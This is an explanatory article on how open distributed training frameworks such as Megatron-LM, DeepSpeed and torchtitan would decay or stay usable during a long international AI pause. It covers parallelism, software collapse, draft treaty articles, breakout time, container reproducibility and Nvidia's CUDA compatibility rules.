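# Software rot in open distributed training frameworks during a long AI pause

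## What a training framework is and why it stops working without maintenance

A training framework is software that splits the training of one AI model across many chips. The best-known open frameworks are Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and torchtitan, and anyone may download, run and change their code. They depend on other software (drivers, compilers, numerical libraries) whose publishers release new versions every few months, and engineers edit the frameworks all year round to keep them working. When the editing stops, a framework tends to fail eventually, even though its own code hasn't changed. Programmers call this software rot.

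Software rot matters for proposals to pause AI development for years, in which governments would agree on, and verify, a halt or cap on training the most capable models. Engineers would move to other work and companies might lose much of their private know-how, but copies of the published frameworks would survive on disks all over the world. The usable floor is the training ability that anyone could still get from those copies, however much other know-how was lost. It depends on how well frozen code, meaning a framework exactly as it stood on the day maintenance stopped, keeps working over the years.

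### Why one model takes thousands of chips

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and work backwards to compute a gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move. An algorithm called the optimiser, most often Adam, then updates the parameters. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

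According to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), there are two obstacles to doing all this on a single accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU) or even on one server full of them. The model does not fit in memory, and the arithmetic would take unrealistically long. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019): four for the parameter and its gradient, and twelve for the optimiser's own records, known as its state. By that count Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 6.5 terabytes before any text goes in, enough to fill 64 of the Nvidia H100 GPUs used for the tests in *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *TorchTitan* puts the training of Llama 3.1 at 30.84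 million GPU-hours on about 16,000 H100s, which is about 80 days, compared with some 3,500 years on one chip.

A framework's main function is to divide the work among chips so that they spend little time waiting for each other. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, and the groups average their gradients before every update. Tensor parallelism splits the model's matrices so that several chips share each multiplication. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass small portions of the batch from one to the next.

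Data parallelism alone wastes memory because every copy of the model has its own full set of optimiser records. Sharding the optimiser state removes this waste. Each data-parallel process stores and updates only its own slice, and the processes exchange the updated parameters at the end of the step. In a worked example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, sharding cut memory use from 120 GB to 31.4 GB per GPU for a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 64 data-parallel processes. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes ZeRO's three stages. Stage one slices the optimiser state, stage two also slices the gradients, and stage three also slices the parameters. PyTorch, the general machine-learning library under all three frameworks, has its own version of stage three, called FSDP.

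Long runs on thousands of chips also suffer hardware failures, so frameworks regularly save checkpoints, which are stored copies of the parameters and optimiser state from which a run can resume. Liang and colleagues describe a trade-off in how to save them. If every chip saves its own piece, saving is fast, but only a run with the same layout of chips can load the files. Merging the pieces first lets other layouts load the file but requires a lot of communication between chips. torchtitan saves the pieces with a description of where each belongs, so a run with a different layout can load them.

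Real runs combine these methods, and the number of GPUs needed is the product of their degrees. One Megatron-LM configuration in *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) trains a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 GPUs with two data-parallel copies, four-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages (2 × 4 × 8 = 64). Each copy processes one sequence of about 8,000 tokens at a time and adds up the gradients of 32 sequences before updating, for a total batch of 64. The right combination depends on how the chips are connected. Tensor parallelism makes chips wait for each other inside every layer, so, according to Liang and colleagues, engineers usually keep it within one server and to eight chips at most, while pipeline parallelism sends much less data and can use slower links. Narayanan and colleagues combined all three methods on 3,072 GPUs and ran training steps of a trillion-parameter model at 52%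 of the chips' theoretical peak speed.

### The three frameworks and their maintainers

Nvidia introduced Megatron-LM in 2019 and still maintains it. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* describes the repository's two parts: Megatron Core, a library of building blocks, and Megatron-LM proper, a set of example training scripts built on that library. Nvidia has benchmarked the code on up to 6,144 H100s and moved all development into the open on GitHub in December 2025. It released *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026) on 19 November 2026. A companion project, Megatron Bridge, provides ready-made recipes for popular models, and the August 2026 release described in Nvidia's *News* updated the performance recipes again.

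DeepSpeed began at Microsoft, where the ZeRO method became its core. Microsoft contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, a vendor-neutral body that hosts open-source AI projects, which announced its acceptance on 7 May 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). The foundation governs the project, but the developers work for various employers. One of DeepSpeed's co-founders, a former lead at Microsoft, is now an engineer at the data company Snowflake, according to Snowflake's *Olatunji (Tunji) Ruwase*. Version 0.20.0 appeared on 12 November 2026, according to pepy.tech's *deepspeed*. Liang and colleagues noted that DeepSpeed depends on Megatron-LM, a rival framework, for tensor parallelism.

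Torchtitan, the youngest of the three, comes from the PyTorch project, and most of the people who wrote its 2025 paper worked at Meta. Meta plans its work on PyTorch's distributed-training code half a year at a time, and a reply about its 2025 plans described torchtitan as Meta's library for large-scale training experiments. PyTorch (2026) lists the paper's first author, Wanchao Liang, as an emeritus maintainer of the distributed-training module, while several co-authors remain active there. The developers' log, PyTorch's *Distributed*, has one torchtitan entry for June 2026, two for August and one for September.

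### One multiplication from recipe to chip

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and following one multiplication shows the layers a framework depends on, which together make up the stack. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per token of text, and let $W$ and $V$ be two weight matrices that the model applies one after the other.

The top layer is the recipe, which is the file of settings for one run: the model's size, the batch size, the number format and the degrees of parallelism. Suppose it sets tensor parallelism to four. The framework then cuts $W$ into four blocks of columns and places one on each of four GPUs, so that

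$$XW = [\,XW_1 \;\; XW_2 \;\; XW_3 \;\; XW_4\,].$$

Each GPU computes its own block and applies the model's nonlinear function to it, which gives $Y_i$ and needs no communication. The framework splits $V$ by rows rather than columns, and each GPU multiplies $Y_i$ by $V_i$. The four GPUs must then exchange data to compute the full answer, $Y_1V_1 + Y_2V_2 + Y_3V_3 + Y_4V_4$.

On each GPU, the product $XW_i$ is one call to PyTorch. PyTorch records the operation for the backward pass and selects a routine that suits the chip and the number format. If its compiler, torch.compile, is switched on, PyTorch fuses the operation with its neighbours and generates new GPU code while the program runs. Nvidia's CUDA libraries for programming its GPUs include cuBLAS, which contains the multiplication routine, and NCCL, which carries out the sum across the four GPUs. The operating system controls the GPU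 through the vendor's driver, which loads the routine into the chip's memory and starts it. The chip then does the multiplication in dedicated circuits.

Each layer relies on details of the one below it, such as function names, argument order, file formats and machine instructions. Some of these dependencies are on specific versions. The documentation of the reinforcement-learning library verl, *TorchTitan Backend*, pairs torchtitan 0.3.0 with PyTorch 2.13 and adds that one of torchtitan's ways of splitting the model needs PyTorch 2.14. DeepSpeed (2026) compiles its own CUDA routines on the user's machine by default, so that machine needs a compiler that still accepts DeepSpeed's older source code.

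### Software collapse

Konrad Hinsen's *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017) gives a clear general account of how such a stack fails. Hinsen, a researcher at a biophysics laboratory of the French research agency CNRS, dislikes the word "rot" because "software does not disintegrate with time." It stops working because what it is built on changes, much as a house falls when an earthquake moves its foundations, so Hinsen proposed the term "software collapse." "Rot" is still the more common name.

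Hinsen divides scientific software into four layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure that scientists share with everyone else, such as operating systems and compilers. The second is general scientific libraries like NumPy, the third is the tools of a particular discipline, and the top layer is the scripts and notebooks of a single project. Each layer depends on all those below it, so a change in any lower layer can break it. The training stack fits this scheme fairly well.

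| Layer of the training stack | Who publishes it | Nearest of Hinsen's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The team behind a run; Nvidia and others publish examples | Project-specific software |
| Framework | Nvidia, the DeepSpeed team, the PyTorch project | Discipline-specific software |
| PyTorch | The PyTorch project | Scientific infrastructure |
| CUDA libraries | Nvidia | Scientific infrastructure |
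| Driver | Nvidia | General infrastructure |
| Chip | Nvidia | None in 2017; part of the foundation in 2019 |

The last row reflects a revision. In *Dealing With Software Collapse*, Hinsen (2019) described a foundation that extends from the actual hardware through the operating system to programming languages and libraries.

In a 2017 post, Hinsen blames changes in software foundations on commercial incentives to keep changing a platform, security fixes that affect the software built on top, and scientists' own habits, since developers in the middle layers often regard one more incompatible change as minor. In March 2026, Nvidia announced that Megatron Core would drop support for Python 3.10 and told developers who build on it to move to Python 3.12. A month earlier, tianyu-l (2026), in *[BC Breaking] Config System Refactor*, replaced torchtitan's settings files with a new system written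 in Python. The title warns that the change breaks backward compatibility, and a recipe in the old format needs either conversion or the older framework. Hinsen considers the project-specific layer the most exposed because hardly anyone maintains it once the project ends. In AI training, that layer holds the settings that made a particular run succeed.

Hinsen limited the scope of this account in a forum discussion, *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, pointing out that the 2019 article addressed computational scientists, who share source code, state its dependencies loosely ("2.3 or higher") and update their systems regularly. Software that ships as a finished program with everything inside would suffer less. Megatron Core and DeepSpeed, two of the three frameworks, closely match Hinsen's description. Megatron Core's package requires PyTorch 2.6 or later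 and DeepSpeed's requires PyTorch without specifying a version, so a fresh installation of either may use a PyTorch version that its developers never tested it with. Nvidia's instructions from 2024, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Megatron-LM & Megatron-Core*, recommend the "latest" container or, failing that, the latest PyTorch, CUDA and NCCL, which means different software every few months. torchtitan has the opposite problem. According to PyTorch's *torchtitan*, each stable release requires particular nightly builds of PyTorch, which are test versions produced daily.

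Hinsen's 2017 post lists four possible responses, all borrowed from house owners in earthquake country. The first is to accept that the software will be short-lived and start again after it collapses. The second is to repair damage as it appears, which is what most of the software industry does and what "maintenance" normally means. One small example is a DeepSpeed fix from March 2026 that restored compatibility with PyTorch versions older than 2.4. The third is to try to make the software robust against changes in the layers beneath it, although Hinsen knew of no proven technique for this. AcaWiki's *Dealing With Software Collapse*, a reader's summary of the 2019 article, suggests that containers, which are stored images of a program together with its libraries, might count. But a container still uses the driver of the machine it runs on. The fourth is to build on stable foundations. Hinsen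 concedes that these are hard to find, and cites the COBOL programs that banks have kept running for decades as proof that they can exist.

Frozen code gets no repairs until someone revives it. Whether it remains usable depends on how much the layers below it change, which the pause's rules partly determine, and on how easily someone could repair or rewrite it later.

### Three tests of a frozen framework

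A framework can stop working in several ways. *The tragic death of open source research software* lists them in the order in which a scientist would meet them. The software may have vanished, fail to install, install but not work, work only on test data, or run on the scientist's own data but give results that make no sense. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, describes a similar sequence, in which a young researcher's rescued program ends up producing nonsense. These frameworks are unlikely to vanish, given that pepy.tech counts more than 37 million downloads of DeepSpeed alone, including automated ones. The later failures are more serious, and large-scale training adds another, since a correct program can be too slow to be worth running. A frozen framework is therefore usable only if its code runs, it trains correctly, and it trains fast enough to make a large run affordable.

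To run, the code must install, compile and complete training steps on the available chips across many machines, and it must resume from a checkpoint. Failures in any of these are usually obvious because the program stops with an error or hangs while one GPU waits for another.

A training run can go wrong without reporting an error. If one GPU treats its quarter of a matrix as the whole, the program may finish every step and produce a worse model. torchtitan's developers ran into this problem during ordinary maintenance. In August 2026 Chien-Chin Huang wrote in their log that ambiguity about whether a tensor (a block of numbers) was complete or only a slice had caused correctness bugs, and described a redesign that removes the ambiguity. Developers usually check training by comparing its loss curve, which records the model's prediction error as training proceeds, with the curve of a known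 good run. In September 2026 Ruisi Zhang used torchtitan to reproduce 23% of the pre-training curve of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. This partial check took four days on 512 H100s, or about 49,000 GPU-hours, even with software that already worked.

Engineers measure speed as model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. Nvidia reports up to 47% for Megatron-LM on H100 clusters. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports about 60%, also on H100s, while *Mecellem Models* (2026), on a family of Turkish legal models, reports a median of 18.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. If Llama's 80-day run had been at 47%, the same run at 18.7% would have taken about 200 days and cost proportionally more.

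Settings alone can account for differences of that size. The Korean model described in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) trained for about 73 days on up to 1,536 H200 GPUs, and dividing the work among the chips differently raised throughput by 174% over a baseline that the site's network had held back. The number format also matters. On 128 H100s, Liang and colleagues made torchtitan 65% faster with compilation and 8-bit arithmetic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists 857 trillion operations per second per GPU for one model in a 16-bit format on Nvidia's GB200, and 1,048 trillion in an 8-bit format with a somewhat different layout.

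All these figures come from maintained code on current chips, so low utilisation doesn't prove that a framework has rotted. The fair comparison for a revived framework is its own recorded speed with the same recipe and type of chip. If no such record survives, nobody can tell whether a slow run comes from decayed software or poorly chosen settings.

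## Which layers a pause would freeze

Anyone assessing frozen code after a pause first has to work out which layers beneath it kept changing. That depends on the pause's rules, which for now have to come from drafts because no governments have agreed on a pause.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the more detailed draft agreements. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that runs the inspections and updates the definitions. Article IV limits training and Article VIII restricts research, but neither mentions software maintenance.

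### What Article IV lets engineers test

Article IV sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. Below $10^{22}$ operations, a run needs no report or approval. From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$, the country must report the run beforehand, with all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Above $10^{24}$, the draft bans training. This ceiling is low by current standards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models had already been trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

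These limits affect maintenance because engineers have to test their changes. An H100 working at half its 16-bit speed performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the compute allowed without approval comes to roughly 5,600 GPU-hours. On the 6,144 H100s of Nvidia's largest Megatron-LM benchmark, that would last about 55 minutes, which is enough time to check whether a framework starts, completes training steps and reloads a checkpoint. Checking the loss curve takes much longer. Ruisi Zhang's partial reproduction of Olmo 3 in torchtitan took about 49,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations at the same speed, so it would need the inspectors' approval. A run the size of Llama 3.1's would exceed the ban's threshold dozens of times over.

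Other articles could rule out even the short tests. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must sit in a monitored facility, and Article VII lets the treaty body restrict the bandwidth between the chips there. Training sends far more data between chips than inference (running a finished model) does, so slow links allow inference and block training. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave the example of a pod of 64 chips with slow connections to everything outside it. Engineers could still test tensor parallelism inside such a pod, but averaging gradients between pods would be very inefficient, and nobody could find out how well a framework runs on thousands of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, five of which limit bandwidth or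 latency.

### Whether Article VIII restricts maintenance

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research. The first is better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. The second is distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The other two are advances in making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones.

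A second draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is worded more broadly. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in training methods that would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use." It also restricts distributed training methods without qualification, and all three frameworks are built for distributed training. A lawyer could argue that the clause targets new research and that these methods are old, but the wording still gives a maintainer more to worry about than the first draft does.

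Fixing a bug such as torchtitan's confusion of slices with whole tensors lets the framework train better models. That is an improvement over the faulty program, but not over what published methods could do on the day the pause began. Neither version of Article VIII specifies which baseline to use. Under Scher and colleagues' wording, few fixes would be "significant" with either baseline, but the website's wording has no such threshold.

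A port is the set of changes that make a program run on a chip or library version it was not written for. Porting a framework to a new driver mostly means changing function calls and build settings. It adds no training method, so it seems to fall outside both drafts. A port to gaming cards is an exception, because the website's draft also restricts methods optimised for "widely available or consumer hardware." Nvidia's own work on the driver would probably continue too, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning says that limits on training would leave physics simulation, graphics and inference alone, and all three need drivers.

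A pause is much more likely to freeze a faster communication routine. If an engineer found a way to average gradients while sending half as much data, the chips would wait less and finish the run sooner but perform the same number of operations. The routine would therefore cut "computational resources" only if they were measured in chip-hours. By that measure the gains can be large, as the 174% rise in A.X K1's throughput showed. Scher and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms has historically cut operations threefold each year, and their research limits are meant to stop that progress.

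The routine has a second problem because Article VIII also applies to research that would undermine verification. A method that needs less bandwidth makes it easier to train over slow links, including links between buildings, so bandwidth limits would be less effective. An older draft treaty, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would probably cover the routine even without this argument, because its definition of "algorithmic improvement" includes reductions in time.

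### What the drafts leave to the treaty body

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a division of the treaty body decides which restricted research is controlled (monitored) and which is prohibited. It also answers researchers' questions about the boundary and can propose changes to it. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body can change the boundary immediately for thirty days, after which the change lapses unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. A maintainer could therefore lose permission to make an edit that was allowed a month earlier.

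The treaty body would also keep a whitelist of the only techniques supervised runs could use. The draft's definitions count "parallelism strategies" among the methods used to create frontier models, so a framework's ways of splitting a model would presumably need to be on the list. During a run, engineers could make only small changes that the treaty body had approved in advance. If a driver update broke something mid-run, the fix might not be an approved change.

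*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban and examines how inspectors could enforce a ban. Its suggested tools include an AI reviewer that reads an organisation's code and flags new training algorithms, and checks that jobs on monitored clusters use only methods that were already known or have no bearing on frontier AI. Both would favour frozen code, because the methods in a framework published before the pause are already known, while each edited version would need a new review.

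Scher also writes that the practice of working in public code repositories "would need to change" for high-risk research. All three frameworks depend on that practice. Even where maintenance stayed legal, fewer people might do it. Scher gives an informal estimate, labelled speculative, that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Many of the frameworks' maintainers work for companies that train large models or sell chips for training them, and those companies would have less reason to pay for the work. An explicit exception for maintenance would reduce legal doubt, but it would also keep training software working for anyone who later broke the agreement.

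### Four scenarios

Because the drafts leave so much open, the table shows what would happen to each layer of the stack under four kinds of pause.

| Layer | A: chips and software both stop | B: frameworks stop, the rest goes on | C: maintenance goes on under a compute cap | D: one bloc stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Frozen | Frozen | Current for small runs, untested for large ones | Current in the active bloc only |
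| Framework | Frozen | Frozen | Maintained | Maintained in the active bloc only |
| PyTorch | Frozen | Changes, with less attention to training | Changes | Changes |
| CUDA libraries and driver | Frozen | Change | Change | Change |
| Chips | Same types, growing old | New types, unless the rules bar new designs | New types, unless the rules bar new designs | New types in the active bloc; elsewhere it depends on trade |

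In scenario A, nothing drifts, and a framework that worked on the last day should keep working as long as its machines do. Hardware is the weak point, because Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of AI chips at only a few years. Of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two cap chip production. One of them, MIRI's, would allow replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion." Scher and colleagues mention a total ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring the factories proves infeasible. Even a total ban wouldn't produce scenario A on its own, because people would keep using existing models and somebody would keep updating the software that runs them.

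Scenario B is the hardest on frozen code. Companies still need drivers, CUDA libraries and PyTorch for inference, science and games, so those layers keep changing while nobody adjusts the training frameworks to match. PyTorch might age unevenly, because its basic operations have many uses outside training but its sharding tool, FSDP, has few.

The hardware could change quickly too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, assumes that installed computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. It would then grow sixteenfold in two years, so at least fifteen sixteenths of it would be newer than the frozen framework. That growth doesn't necessarily mean new kinds of chip. MIRI's draft restricts new designs, so it describes a milder version of B in which the software keeps changing while factories mostly make familiar types of chip.

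In scenario C, engineers are allowed to maintain the frameworks, but large training runs are banned. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, is close to this. The United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with all training confined to audited clusters. Every layer would still change, but engineers could update the framework to keep up with the others. The recipes for very large runs would probably deteriorate most. Engineers could keep them compatible with each new release, but faults that appear only after weeks on thousands of chips would go unnoticed.

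Scenario D is a pause by one country or alliance while its rivals continue. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration rather than an estimate.

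If the active bloc still publishes its code, a software framework frozen in one country could have a maintained descendant in another, and engineers in the first country could catch up by downloading it. But the descendant may suit different machines. China, for example, has an emerging supply chain for its own AI chips, and a framework tuned for those chips would help less on an old Nvidia cluster. MIRI's draft bars its members from sharing, hosting or publishing prohibited research, and a similar rule could cut the halted side off from the code.

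### Breakout time and public code

A September 2026 proposal, written shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, instead bases the limits on breakout time, the time a party would need to go from what a pause permits to what it forbids.

The idea of breakout comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (Congressional Research Service). Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and stockpile only 300 kilograms of it, both for 15 years, and could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges for 10 years (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*). These limits raised Iran's breakout time to more than a year (Arms Control Association, *Appendix D*). The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded the limits, and the breakout time shrank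 again.

For AI, the proposal asks for a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured from the best permitted models to AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The target is long partly because forecasts of AI progress are poor. If an estimate of three years turned out to be wrong, governments might still have one year to react.

The calculation is harder for AI than for uranium because a better AI model helps its developers build the next one, whereas enriching the first half of the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up the second half. The last stretch of AI development may therefore be the quickest, so the limit has to be well below the danger level.

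Regulators could adjust both the strength of the permitted models and the number of chips any one party may hold. A weaker model with twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger one. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, which is already shorter than its target. It therefore suggests, on gut instinct, destroying the weights (the stored parameters) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Developers would then have to start again from weaker models, but they wouldn't have to go back very far, because open-weight models are already widely copied and the proposal puts the best of these six to eight months behind the leading private ones.

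Public training code sets a similar limit. A party that has lost its best weights must train new ones, which requires chips, data, skilled people and a working framework. The software adds almost nothing to the breakout time unless the public frameworks have rotted and the party must first repair or replace them. Whether rot matters against a target of two to three years depends on how long that takes. Gan's equation for progress includes the computing power devoted to research and the productivity of that research, but it has no term for broken software, so it implicitly assumes a working framework.

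A framework that gets twice as much useful work out of each chip has about the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so regulators who set a chip limit based on slow public code would have to lower it if someone published a fast version.

A regulator should be careful about counting on rot. A government planning a breakout could maintain its own copy of a framework at little cost and with few chips, and outsiders could not detect this from the state of the public code. It might also have time to prepare openly, because MIRI's draft treaty requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. The treaty body may use that year to remove the country's means of building superintelligence, but code is much harder to confiscate than chips.

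## Reinstalling frozen code on the chips it was written for

A frozen framework is easiest to revive on the type of chip its maintainers last used, because the compiled code already suits that chip. Reviving it still requires a complete copy of the old software, a driver that supports both the software and the chip, and enough working chips. If the copy is complete, the driver and the chips are more likely to cause problems over a long pause.

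### Seven months of version changes

Nvidia distributes the NeMo Framework, a container that holds Megatron Core and nearly everything else a training run needs. Each release number gives the year and month. Nvidia's *Software Component Versions* lists the contents:

| Component | 25.11 | 26.02 | 26.04 | 26.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.9 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| Megatron Core | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
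| Megatron Bridge (recipes) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Transformer Engine (fast model layers) | 2.9 | 2.12 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| CUDA | 13.0.1 | 13.0.2 | 13.1.1 | 13.2.1 |
| cuDNN (neural-network routines) | 9.13 | 9.18 | 9.20 | 9.21 |

All six components changed in every release. An older edition of Nvidia's *Software Component Versions* goes back to November 2023, when the container included PyTorch 2.1 and Megatron Core 0.4. By June 2026, PyTorch had moved up eleven versions and Megatron Core fourteen. Some packages had disappeared. NeMo Aligner, a tool for tuning models to human preferences, last appears in release 25.02, and the April 2026 list no longer includes the NeMo package itself. If the other layers kept changing at this pace during a pause, as in scenario B, a framework frozen for two and a half years would fall about this far behind.

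The version numbers don't fully identify the software. Release 25.11 contains Megatron Core "dev:0.15.0", apparently a snapshot of a development branch. The PyTorch in all four containers is a pre-release build, so a public copy with the same number may contain different code. One of Nvidia's two lists gives the base of 25.11 as a PyTorch container from June 2025, and the other gives containers from September. September is more plausible, because the previous NeMo release used the June container and had CUDA 12.9, while 25.11 has CUDA 13.0. An archivist should therefore read the versions from the installed software, not the documentation.

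### What to store

A fresh installation downloads most of its parts from servers that companies and volunteers run, and some of those servers may close during a long pause. Anyone who wants to be sure of reviving a framework needs local copies of:

- the finished container image;
- the source code of the framework and of PyTorch, at the exact revisions used, for later repairs;
- wheels (prebuilt Python packages that install without compiling) for every package and everything it depends on;
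- the CUDA toolkit and a compiler of the same age, which DeepSpeed needs;
- the installer for the driver and for Fabric Manager, Nvidia's program for setting up the switches that connect the GPUs in a server;
- the operating system, including its kernel (the core that controls the hardware) and network drivers;
- firmware for the GPUs and network cards;
- the recipe, with the loss curve and speed of a run that worked.

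A general backup could easily miss some of these. For its last few versions, for example, PyTorch published its builds for older GPUs only on its own download server, according to its *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* (2026). A complete copy of PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, wouldn't include them.

Container images disappear quickly. For *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) collected records of 5,298 successful container builds run on GitHub from July to October 2023. The logs gave the online location of 3,620 finished images. Less than two years later, 2,079 of them (57%) were no longer accessible. Most people who publish a container have no reason to keep every old version. Nvidia's images are probably safer because they have many users, but they are still on one company's servers.

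### Rebuilding a container from its instructions

Someone who has lost an image may still have its Dockerfile, the list of commands that builds it. These commands typically name a starting image, download packages and copy in the program. A Dockerfile is small and easy to archive, but it works only if the servers it downloads from still supply a suitable starting image and packages.

Malka and colleagues reran all 5,298 builds, and 3,836 (72%) succeeded. Only 43 of the failures came from a missing starting image. If the same share of the remaining builds failed every two years, about 44% would still build after five years and 19% after ten. This is an extrapolation from a single interval, and the failure rate might fall once the most fragile builds had already failed.

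A successful rebuild doesn't necessarily restore the old software. Among the 1,096 images whose packages Malka and colleagues could compare with the originals, only 70 had exactly the same versions. In half of the 1,096, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Many programs would still run, but torchtitan needs particular nightly builds of PyTorch, and a changed version could stop it from running.

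The usual advice is to write the exact version of every package into the Dockerfile, which programmers call pinning. Malka and colleagues tested this along with other recommended practices and found a real but weak effect, with the practices together explaining only about 5% of the variation in whether a build succeeded. Expert upkeep may matter more. Specialists write the Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, and 106 of 121 (88%) from 2023 still built. Nvidia's containers are probably more like these than like the average GitHub project, although they depend on many more parts.

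Even a rebuild on the same day usually gives a slightly different image. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub projects that had edited a Dockerfile in 2024. Only 1,123 (56%) had a Dockerfile that built, though the failures included inaccessible projects and timeouts. Solarin then built each working Dockerfile twice. Only 30 pairs of images were identical, and standardising the timestamps made another 209 match. Many of the remaining differences were in logs and caches and probably harmless, but 20% of the pairs Solarin examined also differed in compiled files. An inspector during a pause therefore couldn't confirm that a rebuilt container matched an approved one just by comparing their digital fingerprints.

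Studies of old research code have found similar results. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021), which covered mostly social-science projects, about 25% of the published code ran without any cleaning. A ten-year challenge launched in 2019 asked scientists to rerun their own code from papers published before 2010. BSSw's *Ten Year Reproducibility Challenge*, a summary on a website about scientific software, reports 38 participants. One had to recover a program from a floppy disk, and another had lost handwritten notes in a fire. By August 2020, peer reviewers had accepted 13 reports, 11 of which described a success. That rate is much higher than 25%, but the participants were volunteers rerunning their own programs. Strangers reviving a training framework wouldn't have that advantage, although they would have far more documentation and many more surviving copies.

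All this evidence favours storing finished images. Rebuilding is useful as a fallback, and the source code is still necessary for repairs.

### Nvidia's compatibility rules

The CUDA libraries in a stored container have to work with whatever driver the machine has. Nvidia divides CUDA into two parts that users can update separately. The toolkit contains the compiler, the runtime and libraries such as cuBLAS, and a program normally ships with the parts it needs. The driver package includes a library called libcuda, which receives the program's requests, and a component in the operating system's kernel that controls the chip. Nvidia's *Why CUDA Compatibility* gives three rules for combining different versions.

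Backward compatibility covers a driver newer than the toolkit, without conditions. According to Nvidia's *Minor Version Compatibility*, programs built with older toolkits have always kept working on newer drivers.

Minor-version compatibility lets a program run on a driver older than its CUDA toolkit if the driver was released for the same major version of CUDA, the number before the dot. CUDA 13 programs can run on driver 580 or later, and CUDA 12 programs on driver 525 or later. But a program gets an error if it uses a feature introduced in both a newer toolkit and a newer driver. A program that contains PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates for the chip, won't run on the older driver. Nvidia introduced this rule with CUDA 11. Before that, each new toolkit needed a new driver, and CUDA 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 required drivers 410, 418 and 440.

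Forward compatibility lets a driver run code built with a CUDA toolkit from a newer major version. The administrator installs a package with a newer libcuda that works with the old kernel component. According to Nvidia's *Forward Compatibility*, this is available only on data-centre GPUs, some professional cards and Jetson boards (small computers for devices such as robots). Nvidia also chooses which old drivers each package supports. For example, the CUDA 13.4 package works with driver 570, but the 13.5 package does not.

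| CUDA version in the program | Driver on the machine | Rule | Result on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 (NeMo 25.09) | 620 | Backward | Runs |
| 13.2 (NeMo 26.06) | 620 | Backward | Runs |
| 13.2 (NeMo 26.06) | 580 | Minor-version | Runs, except for PTX and features that need a newer driver |
| 13.2 (NeMo 26.06) | 535 | Forward | Runs with a compatibility package |
| 13.5 | 570 | Forward | Nvidia offers no package, so the driver needs an upgrade |

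Frozen code would usually fall in one of the first two rows, where the container stays the same and the driver gets newer. The container's libraries include machine code for the H100, which the chip can still execute. They make the same calls to libcuda, and the newer libcuda still accepts them. An old container should therefore run unedited on an up-to-date machine of the same type.

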